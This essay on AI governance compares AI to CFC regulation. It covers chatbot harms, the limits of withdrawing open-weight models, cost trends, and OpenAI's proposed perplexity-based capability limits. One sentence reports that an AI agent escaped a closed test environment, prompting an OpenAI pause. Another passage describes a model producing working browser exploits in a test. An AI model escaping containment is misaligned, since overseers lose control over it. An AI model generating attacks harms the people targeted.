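Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play fictional characters, took much longer to act. A 14-year-old user died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. The company added some protections for teenagers, but it did not announce an end to open-ended chats for under-18s until 29 October 2025, when it faced several lawsuits and pressure from regulators and Congress. The ban took full effect on 25 November, about 21 months after the death. Minors could still use other features, such as creating stories, and could still chat if they got past the age checks or switched to another company's chatbot.

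The third case involved Grok, built into the social network X by Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In late December 2025 users began asking it to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

On 9 January 2026 X restricted the public image tool to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users, but the tool could still make the same pictures. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Journalists found that they could still produce such pictures through Grok's separate app. Images that people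 had already saved or shared stayed in circulation.

In all three cases the technical change took days or weeks, and most of the delay came before the company decided to make it. OpenAI moved fastest, perhaps because the faulty update was new and the company could restore the old version. Character.AI had to give up a group of regular users to make its restriction. Outside pressure can shorten this kind of delay, and it is easier to apply to one company than to millions of users.

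A hosted model therefore meets the last of the five conditions, that stopping production stops the harm, better than CFCs did. Old refrigerators kept leaking CFCs for decades, but a hosted model produces no more output once its developer switches it off. The main exception is theft, because anyone who stole the parameters could run the model elsewhere. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop cybercriminals or dishonest employees.

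### When anyone can download the model

A developer cannot switch off copies of an image generator that users run themselves. In August 2022 the British company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Its safety filter was a separate piece of code that users could remove. Some people trained their copies further to make sexual images of children.

In the autumn of 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. Stability AI had already removed most explicit pictures from the training data for a later version of its image model, but people who wanted explicit images kept using the earlier versions. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted the official copy of a popular early version from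 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Other users had long since made their own copies, which neither company could delete.

Both Stable Diffusion and Grok let people make sexual images of children. X could block requests on its own servers at any time, though it did so badly. Stability AI and Runway could stop offering the old versions of Stable Diffusion, but they had no control over copies people had already downloaded.

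More capable models can do more harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3 analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser. The programmers had published the fixes, but the updated browser had not yet reached users, so anyone who could work out what a fix repaired could attack them. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and a victim only had to click once.

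This was a test, and nobody has shown that criminals used GLM 5.3 this way. If they did, Z.ai could block them from its own service but not stop them from running a downloaded copy.

Governments would still have some control for a while, because the largest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer and many customers pay a hosting company to run them. One such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A government could order hosts to drop a dangerous model, but the order would not affect criminals who rented computers and installed the model themselves.

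Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. On these averages, if a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January 2027, an open-weight model could match it by about May, or by August if the ability involved hacking. By the end of the year, a model with that ability might run on a home computer. The developer's power to withdraw its closed model would therefore be most useful in the first few months.

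### The price of an old ability

Falling costs also make it harder to keep an AI ability in few hands. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that the cost fell 13-fold a year:

cost after t years = cost today ÷ 13ᵗ

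The cost falls 13-fold each year, so after two years it is 169 times lower. If the Firefox attacks followed the same trend, which Epoch AI did not test, the cost of each would fall from about $1,000 to $77 after one year and $6 after two.

Costs fall fastest for new abilities. The cost of reaching a given score drops by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those points, a new ability becomes about 350 times cheaper in its first two years, twice the fall that the average implies. In one example, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions at 75 percent accuracy fell 725-fold in under 18 months.

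Other ways of measuring give very different results. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted thousands of posted prices for quality, and his index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and customers pay for every token. Roodman and Bye counted only the cheapest model that could reach a given score, whereas many customers buy newer and better ones. Their figure is more relevant to misuse, because a criminal who needs an ability that models had in 2025 can choose the cheapest model that has it. But real tasks need retries and checking, which a test score leaves out.

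All of these figures measure the cost of using a model. Training a new frontier model is getting more expensive. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published these projections:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
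| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Actual spending has also grown quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that money went on serving customers. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Money alone may not be enough to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues believed that Meta had struggled to do so, despite abundant computing power, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

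Matching an older model costs far less than training a leading one. The draft agreement on superintelligence assumes that the computing operations needed for a given ability will keep falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, even without cheaper chips, a developer could match 2025's $500 million training run for about $56 million in 2027. That is one-fiftieth of the projected cost of that year's leading run, and many more companies could afford it.

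Whether concentration helps depends on which models are dangerous. If only the newest ones are, a government will have only a few companies to regulate for as long as training costs keep rising. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to write a working cyberattack, the number of companies to regulate will grow every year after the first model reaches that level.

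Even the short list relies on the assumption that AI progress comes mainly from ever larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this pattern made frontier AI easy to follow, because regulators could track the companies that were buying enough chips and electricity and could roughly predict what a run would produce. Belfield makes the same assumption and warns that better training methods, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case.

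Concentration also gives other countries a reason to develop frontier AI themselves. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. They argue that middle-sized countries should build a frontier model together, so that American or Chinese suppliers cannot cut them off. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. If the plan succeeded, there would be one more frontier developer, backed by several governments.

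### Could a developer gain from limits?

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when it expected to sell substitutes and wanted its European rivals to face the same rules. Some AI developers now ask for limits too, partly for similar reasons.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Its own pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, had come "at a real competitive cost". But the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would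 check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended the week before. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity, and labs could not go below it without proving that their safeguards worked.

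Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although he acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The CFC makers were less open, letting their trade association publish only totals.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures but saw three problems with using perplexity as a limit: it leaves out much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, a model gets better at tasks such as writing code by practising them and learning from its successes. Perplexity is a score from the first stage, so it doesn't reflect that improvement.

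In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same first-stage perplexity. Their overall ability still rose 52 percent as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a margin from 35 to 75 percent. A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. The effect could be smaller, because labs would put more effort into everything the cap did not cover. A limit on CFC-11 alone would have had a similar flaw, since makers could have produced more CFC-12.

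It is harder to see how developers would profit. A CFC quota made the product scarce and raised its price, but a limit on capability would let companies sell as much use of the permitted models as they liked. Once competitors reached the limit, they would all sell much the same product. Cloutier and colleagues write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion, and that investors fear AI models will become a commodity. A limit that stopped the leaders while open-weight developers caught up would make that outcome more likely.

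The leaders could still gain if the limit applied to everyone, because each could then spend less on training without worrying that another would overtake it. Anthropic's $10 billion quarter suggests how much money is at stake. The leaders could also gain if safeguards were so expensive or difficult that smaller rivals took years to comply. Both benefits depend on binding Chinese developers as well, much as DuPont's gain depended on binding the Europeans.

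The lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower transparency bill that became law.

Brockman was also an early donor to Leading the Future, a political group formed in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger rules. Brockman's two positions are compatible if he wants one national or international standard instead of fifty state standards. But a proposal with no first limit and no inspector commits a company to very little. A better test would be whether OpenAI supports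 a law that includes a first limit and an inspector.

The threat of tougher rules has since grown. On 12 November four groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Swenson adds that President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, but that this could change after the Democrats' victory in the congressional elections.

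OpenAI's proposal came 18 days after the lawsuit. The suit was probably not the main reason for it, because Altman had already asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September. Still, a company that expects limits has reason to help write them. Because AI development is concentrated, one California court could in principle order five of the world's leading developers to stop. Its order would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, and existing models would stay in use unless the court went beyond what the plaintiffs requested.

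### Would limits protect the largest companies?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects established companies from competition. Only a large developer can hire hundreds of people to run safety tests and write reports. A ban on publishing model weights would also remove the cheapest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. There is a precedent for this kind of protection in the EPA's CFC rules, which gave new companies no quota.

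Belfield proposes applying the rules only above a high threshold of computing power. Smaller developers would face no burden, and compliance would cost little compared with a frontier training run. This works as long as dangerous models are expensive to train. If a $56 million run can produce a dangerous model, the government must either lower the threshold, which brings in smaller companies, or leave that model unregulated.

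Altman himself warned in August that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In its November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, his company OpenAI praises competition for preventing such concentration of power, but also asks the leading labs to agree on limits among themselves. American competition law generally disfavors agreements between rivals to hold back products, so a joint limit might need the government's approval. Pachocki's version may avoid this problem because each lab would adopt the limits individually.

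Competition policy also conflicted with control when the Federal Trade Commission made Octel keep supplying a rival seller of lead additives. For AI, a government could set the limits itself and let any company that met them enter the market. That would protect incumbents less but give inspectors more developers to watch.
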